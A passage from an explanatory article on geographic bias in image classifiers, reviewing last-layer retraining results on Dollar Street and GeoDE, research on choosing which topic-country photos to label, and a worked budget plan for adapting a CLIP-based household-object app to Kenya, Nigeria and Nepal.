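Training on labelled photos from the target countries has produced much larger gains. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on Dollar Street's training photos. They tested the model on other Dollar Street photos and on 20 classes from GeoDE.

| Model | Dollar Street accuracy | Dollar Street regional gap | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE regional gap |
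|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.5% | 17.1 points | 65.4% | 4.9 points |
| Last layer retrained | 76.8% | 5.5 points | 77.0% | 1.6 points |

Much of the 53-point gain on Dollar Street may come from learning its labels, since some match ImageNet's classes poorly. For example, the only accepted answer for a photo labelled "cutlery" was "wooden spoon". Retraining the last layer can teach it to answer "wooden spoon" for forks without changing the network's features. If photos from the same home appear in both the training and test sets, that overlap may also add to the gain.

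The GeoDE result is stronger evidence of transfer because GeoDE's photos come from different people and homes than Dollar Street's, and the model never trained on GeoDE's labels. An improvement on GeoDE therefore cannot come from memorising Dollar Street's homes.

Even so, part of the 11.5-point gain on GeoDE may come from narrowing the model's choices rather than from better recognition of objects in other countries. More than 900 ImageNet classes match no Dollar Street label, so the retrained model probably seldom predicted them. Ruling out so many wrong answers makes any test of household objects easier. Retraining the layer on European Dollar Street photos alone would be a useful control. If accuracy on African GeoDE photos rose just as much, the geographic variety of the training photos would not be the reason.

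*No Filter* used a labelled split of Dollar Street with 17,228 training photos. Collecting that many at GeoDE's cost of $1.08 per photo would cost about $18,600, excluding the researchers' time. A smaller set may be enough to train a last layer, which has far fewer weights than a whole network.

### Choosing which photos to collect

Collecting equal numbers of photos of everything would waste money on objects that look the same everywhere. In *Annotations on a Budget*, Ignat, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the combinations of topic and country whose photos differ most from existing training data. They used the features of three pretrained models to compare photos from Dollar Street and GeoDE with photos of the same topics from ImageNet and LAION.

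Of 1,501 combinations, 422 had below-average similarity in all three models. Ignat and colleagues recommend labelling these first. The method is better for ranking combinations than for counting how many need photos, because some will always be below average. It also left out 3,329 combinations with fewer than ten photos, which may need new data most.

When a country has too few photos, photos from another country can help. Ignat and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's features and replaced part of the target country's photos with others. Photos from countries where the object looks similar worked better than photos from dissimilar countries or from ImageNet and LAION. When at least half of the local photos were missing, adding photos from dissimilar countries or the web could be worse than adding none.

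Geographic distance is a poor guide to visual similarity, with a correlation of −0.01 across all pairs of countries. For example, Tunisian photos resembled Bolivian ones more than Austrian ones.

### A worked choice with a fixed budget

Suppose a team has a CLIP-based app that recognises 30 kinds of household object. The team trained it on European photos and wants to launch it in Kenya, Nigeria and Nepal. It has $4,320, enough for 4,000 labelled photos at $1.08 each. A sensible plan is to spend just over half of this on finding out what works:

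| Purpose | Photos |
|---|---|
| Pilot set, with 10 photos per class and country | 900 |
| Final test set, with 400 photos per country from different homes | 1,200 |
| Training set | 1,900 |

The team should start with the pilot photos. If local people disagree with the labels, it needs to fix the definitions before buying more photos. It can then use the pilot photos to compare the options that need no new labels, such as adding local descriptions to prompts or switching to a newer model pretrained on worldwide data.

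The pilot also helps the team decide which training photos to buy. Spreading 1,900 photos evenly across the 90 combinations of class and country would give about 21 for each, while concentrating on the 25 weakest would give 76 for each. Ten pilot photos per combination are too few to identify the weakest by accuracy alone, since a model with 70% accuracy has about a 15% chance of getting five or fewer right. The team should therefore also check how unlike the European photos each combination looks, and make sure poor households are well represented.

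Next, the team should retrain the last layer on the European and new photos together, and compare it with a layer retrained on the European photos alone. If the two do equally well on the pilot set, the new photos have added little and the frozen features may be the problem, so fine-tuning more of the network would be worth trying. If users agree to share unlabelled photos, self-training is also worth trying, but DANN probably isn't.

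The team should use the final test set only once, after making all these choices. It should report accuracy for each country and income group. If some homes have several photos, it should average within each home first, as *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* does, so that homes with many photos don't dominate the result.

Because this plan uses target data, the final scores are weak evidence of how the app would perform in a fourth country. To estimate that, the team can retrain the last layer without any Nepalese photos and test the app on the Nepalese pilot set. If most of the improvement in Nepal remains, launching in a similar country without new training photos may be reasonable. If the improvement disappears, the team should budget for local photos in every country it enters.
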